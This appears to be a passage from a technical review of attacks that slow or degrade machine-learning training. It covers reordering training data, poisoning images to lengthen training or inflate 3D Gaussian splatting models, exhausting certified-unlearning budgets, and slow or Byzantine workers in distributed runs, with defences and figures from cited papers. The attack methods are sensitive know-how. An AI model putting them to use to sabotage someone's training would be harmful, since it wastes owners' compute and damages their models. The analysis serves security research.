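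The attacker can reorder whole batches or regroup the examples so that each batch contains examples with similar losses. The table gives test accuracy under low-to-high ordering with batches of 32. CIFAR-100 is a harder set of photographs, and AGNews is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

| Attack in every epoch after the first | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
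| Whole batches reordered, same batches each epoch | 79.1% | 54.0% | 90.4% |
| Whole batches reordered, new batches each epoch | 90.3% | 73.9% | 91.0% |
| Examples regrouped, data recorded once | 30.1% | 20.5% | 59.3% |
| Examples regrouped, data recorded anew each epoch | 10.7% | 56.6% | 49.7% |

Regrouping the examples severely damages the model. In the runs where the attacker recorded the data only once, the best results came in the first epoch, before the tampering began. The harm from reordering fixed batches is harder to notice, because the CIFAR-10 model still gets more than 99% of its training images right but does much worse on new ones. When the batches change from epoch to epoch, reordering them has almost no effect. The remaining differences on photographs are within the 1 to 3 points of variation between runs that Shumailov and colleagues report. None of these figures shows a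 delay, because the attack continues throughout training and the model has no chance to catch up.

### One bad epoch

A test of whether an attack only delays training must give the run time to recover. Shumailov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 100 epochs, attacking only the tenth and leaving the rest in random order. They report that the damage lasted more than 90 epochs and was worst when each batch contained images of a single class. The 3-point deficit at epoch 100, mentioned earlier, came from putting whole batches in low-to-high order.

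Losing ten epochs of progress cannot easily account for that 3-point gap. If the attack had returned the model to random weights, the model would still have had 90 clean epochs, and at epoch 100 it should have matched an untampered model at epoch 90, for a slow-down factor of about 1.1. A model that has nearly finished learning gains little in its last ten epochs, so even a complete restart should have left a much smaller gap.

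The bad epoch may have left the weights in a worse position than a fresh start would have, or the gap may be partly chance, since 3 points is at the top of the normal variation between runs. Either way, the experiment does not show a pure delay. Determining whether the loss is permanent would require longer training with several seeds.

There is some theoretical reason to expect recovery from a short attack. For plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, Shumailov and colleagues derive a limit that has roughly this form:

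smallest squared gradient so far ≤ (L₁ − L\*)/(ηt) + noise + bias

L₁ is the loss at the start, L\* is the lowest possible loss and t is the number of steps. The first term shrinks as training continues. The noise comes from estimating the gradient on small batches, and a lower learning rate reduces it. The bias measures how far the attacker's choice of batches pushes the weights away from the true downhill direction, averaged over all the steps so far. More training does not remove the bias if the attack never stops, but if the attack lasts for one epoch, its share of the average shrinks with every clean epoch that follows.

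So the theory suggests that a brief attack delays training and a continuous one does lasting damage to the result. The team demonstrated the continuous attack on a two-parameter model trained to fit a straight line to noisy points. The model found the best line when the points came in random order, but when they were sorted by error, its parameters kept swinging around the right values without settling.

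However, the limit concerns the size of the gradient, and a small gradient does not guarantee a good model. A neural network's training can settle on many different sets of weights, some better than others. A single bad epoch might therefore make it settle on a worse set, which further ordinary training would not correct.

### What five epochs can show

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They try to silence ReLU neurons by choosing which examples come first, without changing the starting weights. Their attacker knows the model and the data, and builds the opening sequence one example at a time, always picking the example that leaves the weights of a chosen layer with the lowest sum. Lower weights make a neuron's total input more likely to be negative, which silences the neuron. The rest of the training set follows as usual.

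On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, an opening sequence of 100 examples lowered the accuracy reached after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. The results after each epoch give a rough estimate of the slow-down factor at several targets.

| Target accuracy | Epochs, clean run | Epochs, attacked run | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 94% | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
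| 95.5% | 4 | more than 5 | more than 1.25 |

The attacked run had not reached 95.5% when the experiment ended. The factor rises across the first three targets, which would fit a lasting loss better than a single early setback.

The differences are too small to support either reading. Each condition had only one run, with one seed. A sequence of 20 examples did more damage than one of 50, and the clean run lost a tenth of a point between its second and third epochs. Li and colleagues compare the attack with a clean run rather than with a range of random opening sequences, so chance differences in data order could explain much of a gap of less than one point.

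Their poisoning attacks had much larger effects. The attacker first puts a private copy of the network into a damaged state, either by ordering the data or by a soft knockout. They then synthesize images whose gradients resemble the damaged network's gradients for a particular digit, and add 200 of these images to the victim's training set. Although the victim starts from its own random weights and shuffles all the data, most of these runs had only about 86–88% accuracy after five epochs, compared with 96% for clean training.

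The poisoned runs that recovered did so suddenly. In one, with poison labelled as the digit 6, accuracy stayed at about 86–87% for four epochs and then jumped to 94–95% in the fifth. If the experiment had stopped one epoch earlier, this run would have looked like the ones that lost nine points and did not regain them within five epochs. Those runs might also have recovered with more training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a deficit after five epochs does not show that the model cannot recover.

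Adding more poison did not lengthen the delay. When the attacker added 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, accuracy returned to about the clean level by the third epoch in one version of the attack and by the fourth in the other. One possible explanation is that poison for a single digit stops the network from recognising one class. With ten roughly equal classes, that would lower accuracy by about ten percentage points, and accuracy would jump once the network learned the missing class. Accuracy for each digit would test this explanation, but the reported curves show only overall accuracy.

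### Attacks that stop learning or lower its ceiling

For comparison, other ways of tampering with the randomness in training produce clearer failures. Dropout is a common technique that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons at each step, often half of them, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) let an attacker choose which neurons to switch off while keeping to the expected number.

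In their most damaging version for overall accuracy, the attacker always switches off the neurons with the strongest outputs, so the weights behind those outputs receive no updates. Averaged over five runs, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.1% on MNIST, from 82.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100. The lower figures are close to what guessing would give. The runs lasted between 5 and 20 epochs. Unlike in Li and colleagues' curves, the loss on held-out data never fell, so training had stopped, at least while the attack continued.

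The same attacker had much less effect with less control over training. When dropout switched off only 10% of neurons instead of half, accuracy recovered on all three datasets. A cruder attack, which always discarded the first half of each batch, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points after 12 epochs, and Yuan and colleagues say the model can quickly make up the difference. They had hoped to slow training significantly and treated this result as a failure.

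As with the soft knockout, the attacks went quickly from causing a small, recoverable loss to preventing almost all learning. A long delay followed by full recovery would require a setting between the two, and the right setting seems to depend on the task. In another experiment, the attackers suppressed most of the signal from one class of images. The network still learned that class almost normally on MNIST, but on the two harder datasets it did not catch up before the run ended.

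*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a sabotage attack that does the opposite. Training takes its usual time but levels off too early, and the attack aims to leave the finished model 1 to 3 points below the accuracy it could have reached. This is an accuracy attack by the definitions used here, although the paper presents it as sabotage of convergence.

An attack that lowers the final result can still delay the owner. Rahaman and colleagues describe the drop as irreversible, so training for longer would not recover the lost points. An owner who wanted them would have to repeat the whole run, for a slow-down factor of 2 if the second run was not attacked.

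### What might carry over to large language models

Most of these experiments used small networks. ResNet-50, which Shumailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, has about 25 million weights, while a large language model has billions. Several differences other than size affect whether the attacks would work on large language models.

The attack on data order begins by recording a full pass through the training set. When training lasts for 100 epochs, this takes only 1% of the run. Reflection AI's Beam made an average of only 1.73 passes through its data. If every text had been repeated equally often, an attacker who waited for the first pass to end would have missed the first 58% of the run. The attacker could record and reorder a shorter stretch, but the experiments did not test that. The surrogate would also have to score trillions of tokens.

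Large batches also make reordering less effective. Beam used about 50 million tokens per step, and averaging over so much text leaves less difference between batches for an attacker to exploit. Regrouping can still work however large the batch is, because an attacker who fills a batch with similar examples keeps those differences from averaging out. The AGNews results suggest that text gives no special protection, since regrouping cut accuracy sharply, while reordering whole batches had no clear effect. But that model was a small classifier, and its results could vary by as much as 15 points between runs.

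Rearranging the starting weights should be harder to carry over to language models. Many of them use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which usually let some gradient through when a neuron's total is negative. They also rescale the signals between layers and have shortcut connections that carry information past a layer even if that layer contributes nothing. Companies that adapt an existing model start from trained weights, so an attacker has no random weights to rearrange.

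Using a different activation function does not fully prevent these attacks. Grosse and colleagues designed a separate attack for networks that use the sigmoid function, whose output is never exactly zero. The attack shrinks most of the starting weights while preserving their overall mean and variance. On the credit data, it lengthened training from about 1,200 epochs to as many as 2,000, with accuracy slightly below normal. An attacker who knew the design of a language model might find a similar attack, but it would have to work in a far larger network with better safeguards against vanishing gradients.

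Training on each text only once or twice can also make it harder to recover from a short attack. An image classifier trains on the same examples again in the next epoch, in a harmless order, but a language model may never return to the text it processed during the attack. Unless the owner notices and repeats that text, the model may end up learning less from it, even if its overall loss soon returns to normal.

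## Can poisoned data make training take longer?

A data supplier can attack training without access to the owner's training software, which an attacker would need to tamper with the starting weights or the order of the data. Shuffling the data does not remove the poisoned examples. Poisoned data alone can increase the computation an owner needs by making examples harder to learn, making the model grow, or making the finished model harder to change later.

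### Images that are harder to learn

In *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning*, Chen and Li (2023) tried to lengthen the training of image classifiers while leaving their accuracy almost unchanged. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and for a clear photograph of a truck, the probability of "truck" is close to 1. They altered photographs so that a classifier still chose the right label, but by a small margin. With ten labels, they aimed for a probability of 0.15 or 0.2 on the right one and divided the rest equally among the other nine. They expected a network to need more epochs to learn from such images.

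The attacker first trains a surrogate classifier. A program then changes an image's pixels in small steps that bring the surrogate's probabilities closer to the ones the attacker wants, while keeping the total change within a limit. The altered image replaces the original and keeps its label. The training set stays the same size, so each epoch takes as long as before. Chen and Li measure training length in epochs.

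They poisoned 2%, 10% or 18% of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (digits cropped from real-world photographs). The surrogate was always a ResNet-50, but some of the victims were networks of other designs. Victims stopped training either when accuracy had not improved for 40 or 60 epochs, which is called early stopping, or as soon as accuracy reached a target.

With early stopping, one version of the attack made ResNet-50 train for 5%, 30% and 32% more epochs on CIFAR-10 as the poisoned share rose. With 18% of the data poisoned, the network finished with 94.30% accuracy, which Chen and Li report as a loss of 0.7 points. Results for other networks were less regular, and a few poisoned runs ended sooner than clean ones. Early stopping is also a doubtful measure of delay, because a tiny improvement late in training restarts the countdown to stopping. A longer run therefore does not show that the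 owner waited longer for a good model.

### Where the 88% comes from

Chen and Li report that their attack lengthens training by as much as 88%, for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 18% poison and a target of 89% accuracy. Epoch counts can be inferred from the percentage changes they publish. At the 89% target, every change for ResNet-50 is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the clean run took 16 epochs and the run with 18% poison took 30. The same reasoning gives the epoch counts in the other rows.

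| Target accuracy | Epochs, clean run | Epochs, poisoned run | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 12 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 87% | 16 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 88% | 16 | 22 | 1.38 |
| 89% | 16 | 30 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 26 | 44 | 1.69 |
| 91% | 38 | 54 | 1.42 |
| 92% | 56 | 83 | 1.48 |
| 93% | 101 | 123 | 1.22 |

The clean run passed 87%, 88% and 89% in the same epoch, so the largest factor is partly due to a lucky jump in that run. If the clean run had taken 20 epochs instead of 16, the factor would have been 1.5. Across all three networks and all three shares of poison, 19 of the 72 results for this version of the attack show no increase or a decrease.

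At the 93% target, which is closest to the 94.89% accuracy of a fully trained clean network, the increase was 22%. The other two networks took 17% and 20% longer with the same share of poison. These figures are close to what we would expect if the network learned nothing from the poisoned images. Only 82% of each epoch would then be useful, so the network would need about 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many epochs. Replacing the same images with blank or randomly speckled ones would show whether the careful crafting adds to the slow-down, but Chen and Li did not try this. They leave the reasons for the slow-down to future work.

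The slowdown on SVHN looks far larger. With 18% poison, ResNet-18 needed 974% more epochs to reach 94% accuracy, which implies 247 instead of 23. Yet the same poisoned network had reached 93% in 18 epochs, one fewer than the clean network. The clean network's accuracy was only 94.36%, barely above the 94% target. If the poison lowered the best achievable accuracy by a few tenths of a point, that alone could explain the apparent delay. ResNet-50, which had a higher clean accuracy of 95.16%, reached 94% in 11% fewer epochs with poison than without.

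Under both stopping rules, the data affect how long training lasts. An owner who always trains for 200 epochs would do the same amount of training with or without the poison. Chen and Li acknowledge that other stopping rules may prevent their attack from working.

### Images that make the model grow

A ResNet has the same number of weights whatever data it is trained on, so each training step takes the same amount of computation. In 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from photographs, the model's size can change during training. Each scene gets its own model, made of soft coloured blobs called Gaussians. At each step, the program draws the scene from one camera's viewpoint, compares the drawing with the photograph and adjusts the blobs. It adds blobs where the drawing still fits badly and removes those that have become almost transparent. Detailed scenes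 end up with more blobs, which take more memory and time.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-splat*, turn this flexibility against the owner. Their attacker looks for altered photographs such that the model that fits them best is as expensive as possible to train. No program can follow a gradient towards higher cost, because adding a blob is an abrupt change. Lu and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

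TV = Σ √[(difference from the next pixel down)² + (difference from the next pixel across)²]

A plain wall scores close to zero and a speckled one scores high. To reproduce the speckle, the model needs more blobs.

Speckling each photograph separately works much less well, because the speckles in one view conflict with those in another and no arrangement of blobs can match both. The attacker instead trains a private model of the scene, renders a view from it, sharpens that view within the permitted limit, and trains the model for one step on the result. Repeating this for many views builds up a false texture that looks consistent from every angle.

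In the main tests, each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Scene | Blobs, millions | Peak memory, GB | Training time, minutes | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog (synthetic) | 0.19 → 1.15 | 3.3 → 29.7 | 8.6 → 17.4 | 2.03 times |
| Room | 1.5 → 7.1 | 12.3 → 46.2 | 25.4 → 48.0 | 1.89 times |
| Bicycle | 5.8 → 10.1 | 17.7 → 27.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 | 1.33 times |
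| Courthouse | 0.60 → 0.73 | 11.4 → 12.7 | 13.8 → 14.5 | 1.05 times |

Without a limit on the changes, training took up to 5.3 times as long, but the damage to the photographs was easy to see. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, repeated the limited attack on 38 scenes. Average training time rose by a factor of 1.33, 1.58 or 1.64, depending on the dataset. On their hardware, training on the room took 2.35 times as long, compared with 1.89 in the original test.

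Training on the room took 30,000 steps with or without the attack, so the poison raised the time per step, t, without changing the number of steps, K. Chen and Li's poison instead increased K and left t the same.

These ratios are not strictly slow-down factors, because the poisoned run also produces a less accurate model of the real scene. In *RemedyGS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher is better. Across nine real scenes, the attack lowered the average from 27.5 to 24.7, which corresponds to nearly twice the squared error. For the room alone, it fell from 31.7 to 26.5. Lu and colleagues report almost no loss on the room, perhaps because they compared the model's output with the poisoned photographs it was trained on.

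The attacker also has to control most of the photographs. With 20% of the room's images poisoned, training took 26.5 minutes, about a minute longer than normal, and with 60% it took 34.1. A customer of a company that sells splatting as a service would have this control, because each customer uploads all the images of a scene. The unlimited attack on the room took about 42 minutes of computation to prepare and added 51 minutes to the victim's training. That is little gain from a single upload, but the attacker could submit the same images again without repeating the preparation.

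Training can run out of memory before the extra time becomes a problem. Lu and colleagues also tested their images on Mip-Splatting, a variant that uses more memory. On the bicycle scene, it used up all 80 GB of the processor's memory, so the run never finished.

### Capping the model's size

An obvious response is to limit the number of blobs. Lu and colleagues tried this on the poisoned room. With clean images, the room needs 1.5 million blobs.

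| Limit on blobs | Peak memory, GB | Quality, decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 14.2 | 19.0 |
| 4 million | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| 6 million | 36.2 | 28.0 |
| None | 46.2 | 29.1 |

The tightest limit keeps memory near its clean level of 12.3 GB, but the quality is so low that Lu and colleagues call the result nearly unusable. The program cannot distinguish real detail from false texture, so it uses many of its permitted blobs on the false texture and has too few left for the scene. No single limit suits every scene. Six million blobs were almost enough for the room, but with the same limit, the poisoned bicycle scene reached a quality of only 20.3 decibels.

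A limit reduces quality more for some subjects than others. Li and colleagues found that it lowered the average quality of poisoned real scenes from 24.7 to 22.6 decibels but made almost no difference to eight synthetic objects. When the limit does lower quality, the attack still does harm, even though the owner regains some time and memory.

### Data that are expensive to remove

Marchant and colleagues target how a model's owner handles later requests to delete people's data, rather than the first training run. Privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to erasure, which may extend to models trained on their data. The sure way to comply is to retrain without that data, but this is slow. Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the existing weights.

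The method they attack, by Guo and colleagues (2020), works on simple linear models. It estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted example and moves them by that amount, which is about a thousand times faster than retraining. Each estimate is slightly wrong and the errors add up, so the owner hides them by adding random noise to the original training. The unlearning is called "certified" because, as long as the errors stay small compared with the noise, nobody can reliably tell the adjusted model from one retrained without the data.

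The owner therefore has an error budget. After each deletion, the program raises a running bound β on the accumulated error:

β ← β + γ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖

Δθ is the change in the weights, X is the remaining data, and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. The program retrains from scratch when

β > σε / √(2 log(1.5/δ))

where σ is the strength of the noise, and ε and δ set how closely the adjusted model must resemble a retrained one. A stricter guarantee means a smaller budget.

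Removing an example that strongly affects the weights produces a large Δθ, which uses up much of the budget. The attacker poses as one or more ordinary users and makes small changes to their own examples to increase this effect. Once the owner has trained on these examples, the attacker asks the owner to delete them. Marchant and colleagues used between 20 and 50 poisoned examples in the tests below and averaged the results over 100 simulations.

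| Data | Deletions before retraining, ordinary | Deletions before retraining, poisoned | Accuracy, ordinary and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 | 95.4%, 95.4% |
| All ten handwritten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 75.6%, 75.6% |
| Human activity from sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 83.8%, 83.6% |

If a quick deletion costs one unit of computation and retraining costs 1,000, the average deletion in the first row costs about 8.5 units without the attack:

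(132 + 1,000) / 133 ≈ 8.5

With the attack, it takes about 110 units, which is 13 times as much as without the attack but still only a ninth of what retraining for every request takes. But with weaker noise and different training settings, the first poisoned request triggered retraining immediately, and the saving disappeared.

The attacker doesn't need to see the owner's training data. In a test on the ten digits, poison crafted with similar data from another source allowed 19.0 deletions before retraining, hardly more than the 18.5 in the table. But each request removes one of the poisoned examples, so they eventually run out. To continue, the attacker has to contribute new data and wait for the owner to train on them.

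Of the poisoning attacks described here, this one comes closest to pure delay. Accuracy hardly changes, and each retraining takes the usual time, but the owner has to retrain more often. However, the experiments used only linear models, and nobody had a certified method for deep networks when Marchant and colleagues published their work.

Not all later papers on unlearning consider this problem. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) lists "running time attacks" as a separate form of misuse. The threat model in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) covers induced errors and leaks of private information, but not increased computation. It also assumes that no adversary has crafted data to distort the similarity measure the method relies on.

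### Cost has to depend on the data

All these attacks need some part of the owner's procedure to do more work for some data than for other data. That part is the stopping rule in Chen and Li's experiments, the rule for adding blobs in splatting, and the error budget in certified unlearning. Lu and colleagues point out that most learning methods have no such part, because the amount of computation hardly changes with the data once the owner has chosen the settings.

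Poisoned text can't lengthen the training of a large language model on a fixed budget of tokens, because a step on useless text takes as long as a step on good text. In Reflection AI's Beam run, for example, it could have made the model worse but could not have delayed the end of training. If the company had then extended the run, that decision would have had the same role as Chen and Li's stopping rule.

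Fixing the amount of computation used for unlearning has a similar effect. Marchant and colleagues note that some methods for deep networks run for a set number of iterations, so poisoned data can't slow them down. The poison might instead leave the deleted data partly in place or the model in an unpredictable state. Methods that compute the exact answer directly, which exist for linear regression and a few other simple models, avoid both problems.

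The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs also varies widely. A few dozen examples were enough against unlearning, because the attacker chooses which examples the owner must delete. Matching the 18% share of poisoned data in Chen and Li's strongest tests would be much harder in a large language model. For Beam, it would have taken about 2.5 trillion tokens of poisoned text.

Some large models do not fully meet the condition that each training step takes a fixed amount of time. Reinforcement learning is one exception, because answer lengths vary. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, might also slow down if the data led them to send too many tokens to the same machine. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

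## Can one slow or hostile machine hold up a distributed run?

Poisoned data can change the length of a training step only in unusual systems. Someone who controls one machine in a distributed run can slow training more directly, because the other machines may have to wait for that machine or update the model using what it sends.

### The slowest machine sets the pace

Because every step of a synchronous run waits for its slowest worker, even rare slowness is expensive. Suppose a run has 1,000 workers and each is slow on 0.1% of steps, independently of the others. A step finishes on time only if all 1,000 workers do, so the share of late steps is

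1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose every step waits for the slowest worker, and each worker is independently slow on 0.1% of steps. With 100 workers, under 10% of steps would be late. With 1,000 workers, about 63% would be, and with 10,000, almost all. If a slow step takes twice as long as a normal one, each worker's own slow steps add only 0.1% to its time, but the run with 1,000 workers takes 63% longer.

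A worker that is slow on every step can do harm with a much smaller slowdown. If one worker always takes 20% longer to compute its gradient, a 30-day run takes nearly 36 days, and the other 999 workers sit idle for about a sixth of that time. The run slows by a little less than 20% because the slow worker doesn't lengthen the exchange of gradients. If the exchange takes half a second of a three-second step, only the other 2.5 seconds grow by 20%, and the whole step becomes 17% longer. Slowing a second worker by the same amount adds no further delay, so an attacker needs only one machine.

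Machines can also be slow without an attacker. In *Accelerating ALLREDUCE with a Persistent Straggler*, Devraj, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the same GPU came last in 98% of steps in one test on a small server. They redesigned the gradient exchange so that the other GPUs combine their gradients while they wait for the slow one, which made the exchange 22% faster on eight GPUs. But no GPU can finish the step until the slow GPU's gradient arrives.

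### Waiting inside the model

A large language model usually doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers split the model as well as the data. Tensor parallelism divides the big matrix multiplications within each layer among several GPUs, which have to exchange partial results as they go. A slow GPU therefore holds up its group many times in a single training step.

Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. The software cuts each batch into m pieces and sends them through p stages. If a normal stage takes one unit of time per piece and one slow stage takes r units, a pass through the pipeline takes

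p − 1 + m × r

With four stages and eight pieces, the normal time is 11 units. If one stage takes 20% longer, the total rises to 12.6 units, an increase of 15%. With 64 pieces the increase is 19%, because the slow stage is busy for almost the whole pass.

Large runs combine all three kinds of parallelism, and delays pass from one to the next. The slow GPU holds up its tensor group, the group holds up its pipeline, and the pipeline holds up every other copy of the model when they exchange gradients. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes fault tracing at ByteDance, reports that a stall in one exchange can spread across a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. *Malleus* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single slow GPU made existing training software take about twice as long. The system it presents reduces the effect by giving slow GPUs less work.

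### Moving on without the slowest

A run can avoid this problem if it doesn't wait for every worker. *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* (2026) analyses a synchronous method in which the server moves on as soon as m of the n workers have answered. It assumes that all workers are equally fast, except for at most a fraction p that are slow or idle at any moment. If p is below 0.4, the method's training time is within a constant factor of the best possible for any m between n/5 and (1 − 2p)n. With 1,000 workers and at most 100 slow or idle at any moment, the server could wait for anywhere between 200 and 800 answers, so one slow worker would hardly matter.

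This works only if the workers are interchangeable. GPUs in a pipeline are not, because each one holds layers that the rest of its pipeline needs. *Malleus* points out that removing one GPU leaves the whole pipeline unable to run.

In federated learning, each device has its own data, so workers are not interchangeable. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that hostile participants can be slow on purpose, and that a server has trouble telling them from people with old phones. Waiting for late devices slows training, but ignoring them may make the model worse on the kinds of data they hold.

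### Stops and repeated work

Forcing a run to stop costs it the progress since its last checkpoint and the time it needs to restart. If stops come at random, the average loss per day is

stops per day × (checkpoint interval / 2 + restart time)

With one forced stop a day, a checkpoint every two hours and a 30-minute restart, the run loses 1 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.5 hours a day. The slow-down factor is 24/22.5, or about 1.07. With the well-timed stops described earlier, the run would lose 2.5 hours a day.

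One stop a day is not unusual. According to Deng and colleagues, ByteDance has at least one failure a day in its clusters, and Microsoft has reported one every 45 minutes. Meta had 419 interruptions while training Llama 3, or 7.8 a day. With checkpoints every two hours and 30-minute restarts, it would have lost 11.6 hours a day, nearly half the run.

A run of that size therefore has to save more often and restart faster. Suppose a save takes 18 seconds, as on Lablup's cluster, and a restart takes 9.7 minutes, as for Beam. At Meta's failure rate, the standard formula gives a checkpoint interval of about ten and a half minutes. Each stop then delays the run by about 15 minutes, which adds up to about two hours a day. An extra forced stop would add another 15 minutes, a sixth of the delay in the first example, so preparing for ordinary faults also limits how much a saboteur can delay the run.

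That limit is weaker when a run stops without a clear error. In one case at ByteDance, a defective GPU made every machine hang at almost the same moment. The job sat idle for ten minutes until a timer ended it, and the engineers still had to find the GPU after that.

### One false update

Slow or stopped machines leave the learning itself alone. A Byzantine worker can instead answer on time and send a false update.

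If a run combines updates by plain averaging, one hostile worker that knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose the updates are single numbers and four honest workers send 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. If a fifth worker sends −18, the average becomes (8 − 18)/5 = −2, and the model moves just as far in the opposite direction. The proof also covers any weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero weight.

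The attacker could also try only to slow training, by sending the small reversed updates described earlier, which shrink the average without reversing it. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which often but not always slows training. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so they would largely cancel a constant reduction.

Blanchard and colleagues measure training time in rounds, not seconds. In their model, the server treats a missing update as zero, so a worker that never answers shrinks the average slightly but doesn't make the server wait. Much of the later theory also uses rounds, so a proof that training survives Byzantine workers gives little information about how many seconds it takes.

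### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. The simplest such rule is the median, the middle value after sorting. If several honest updates are near 2, a single update of −18 hardly changes the median.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, works on whole vectors. It assumes that at most f of the n workers are hostile, with 2f + 2 < n. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, then uses the update with the smallest total. The server leaves out the farther updates because otherwise one hostile worker could send a very distant update to shift the centre of the group, and a second could send an update at the new centre.

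Krum can make training slower even when it works. The server must compare every pair of updates, so 20 workers require 190 comparisons and 1,000 workers require almost 500,000, and each comparison covers all the model's weights. In its basic form, Krum also uses only one worker's gradient per step, which loses the noise reduction from averaging many.

The proof behind Krum requires the gradient to be large compared with the noise in each worker's estimate. With 20 workers, up to four of them hostile, it must be about 9.5 times as large. Larger batches reduce the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their size, so if the noise is now as large as the gradient, each worker needs a batch about 90 times bigger. The condition also gets harder to meet as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks near convergence and the noise may not.

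Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show that such rules can fail with no attacker. They trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Krum and two kinds of median discarded gradients from the rarer digits as outliers. Accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits.

Their alternative, centred clipping, starts from the previous step's combined update and limits how far each worker's update can differ from it. If the limit is τ and there are n workers, no worker can shift the result by more than τ/n. The server's work grows in proportion to the number of workers, so clipping takes much less computation than Krum on a large cluster. The mathematical guarantee is loose. It covers at most 10% hostile workers, and its error bound contains a constant of 4,000, which the team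 did not try to reduce.

### Biases too small to reject

Honest gradients differ because each comes from a different batch, which can make a hostile update hard to detect. Suppose five honest workers send 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and two hostile workers each send 1. None of the values is an outlier, but the median falls from 2 to 1.5. The model moves three quarters as far, and if progress is proportional to the size of the update, training takes a third longer.

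Now suppose the batches are smaller and the honest updates are −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their median is still 2. If both hostile workers again copy the lowest honest value, −2, the median becomes 0 and the model doesn't move. The attack now stops training instead of delaying it because the honest updates are more spread out. That spread usually grows relative to the gradient as a model nears convergence, so this kind of attack might only delay the early part of a run but prevent the last part from finishing.

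Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule for combining gradients can fully prevent hostile workers from disrupting training if it ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps. With such a rule, the error left after any number of steps is at least proportional to δσ², where δ is the share of hostile workers and σ² is the variance of the honest gradients.

Their remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its recent gradients, a technique called momentum:

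mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the worker's new gradient and β sets how slowly old ones fade. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. Averaging partly cancels the random errors in honest gradients, which makes a bias that always points the same way easier to detect. The method depends on the same workers being hostile throughout, because past behaviour would not help identify attackers who could take on new identities at every step.

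### How much speed remains

With momentum and a suitable robust rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training still converges. If n workers draw on the same data and T is the number of steps, the average squared gradient falls roughly as

√[(σ²/T) × (1/n + δ)]

With δn hostile workers, the owner needs about 1 + δn times as many steps to reach the same value as without them. One hostile worker therefore doubles the number of steps in this bound, however large the cluster is.

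The result depends heavily on the assumptions about noise. The formula allows for rare, very large honest gradients, so the server can't safely reject every large update. If honest gradients never exceed a known size, clipping leaves a smaller error, proportional to δ² instead of δ, and the same calculation gives 1 + δ²n.

| Workers | Hostile workers | Factor if the owner knew and removed them | Factor if noise has no fixed limit | Factor if noise has a fixed limit |
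|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.05 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.11 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.001 | 2 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.11 | 101 | 11 |

These factors leave out constants and describe what the proofs can guarantee, so a real attack may slow training far less. They suggest that most of the slowdown comes from not knowing which workers are hostile. For losses with a single valley, *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) proves that its method keeps nearly as much of the speedup from parallel work as any method could.

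Papers in this field often report that a robust method has the "same order" of convergence as ordinary training, which can hide a large slow-down. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves such a result, in which the bound on the gradient falls with the fourth root of the number of steps but includes an extra factor that grows with the share of hostile workers. If that factor were 1.2, training would need 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as many steps to reach the same bound.

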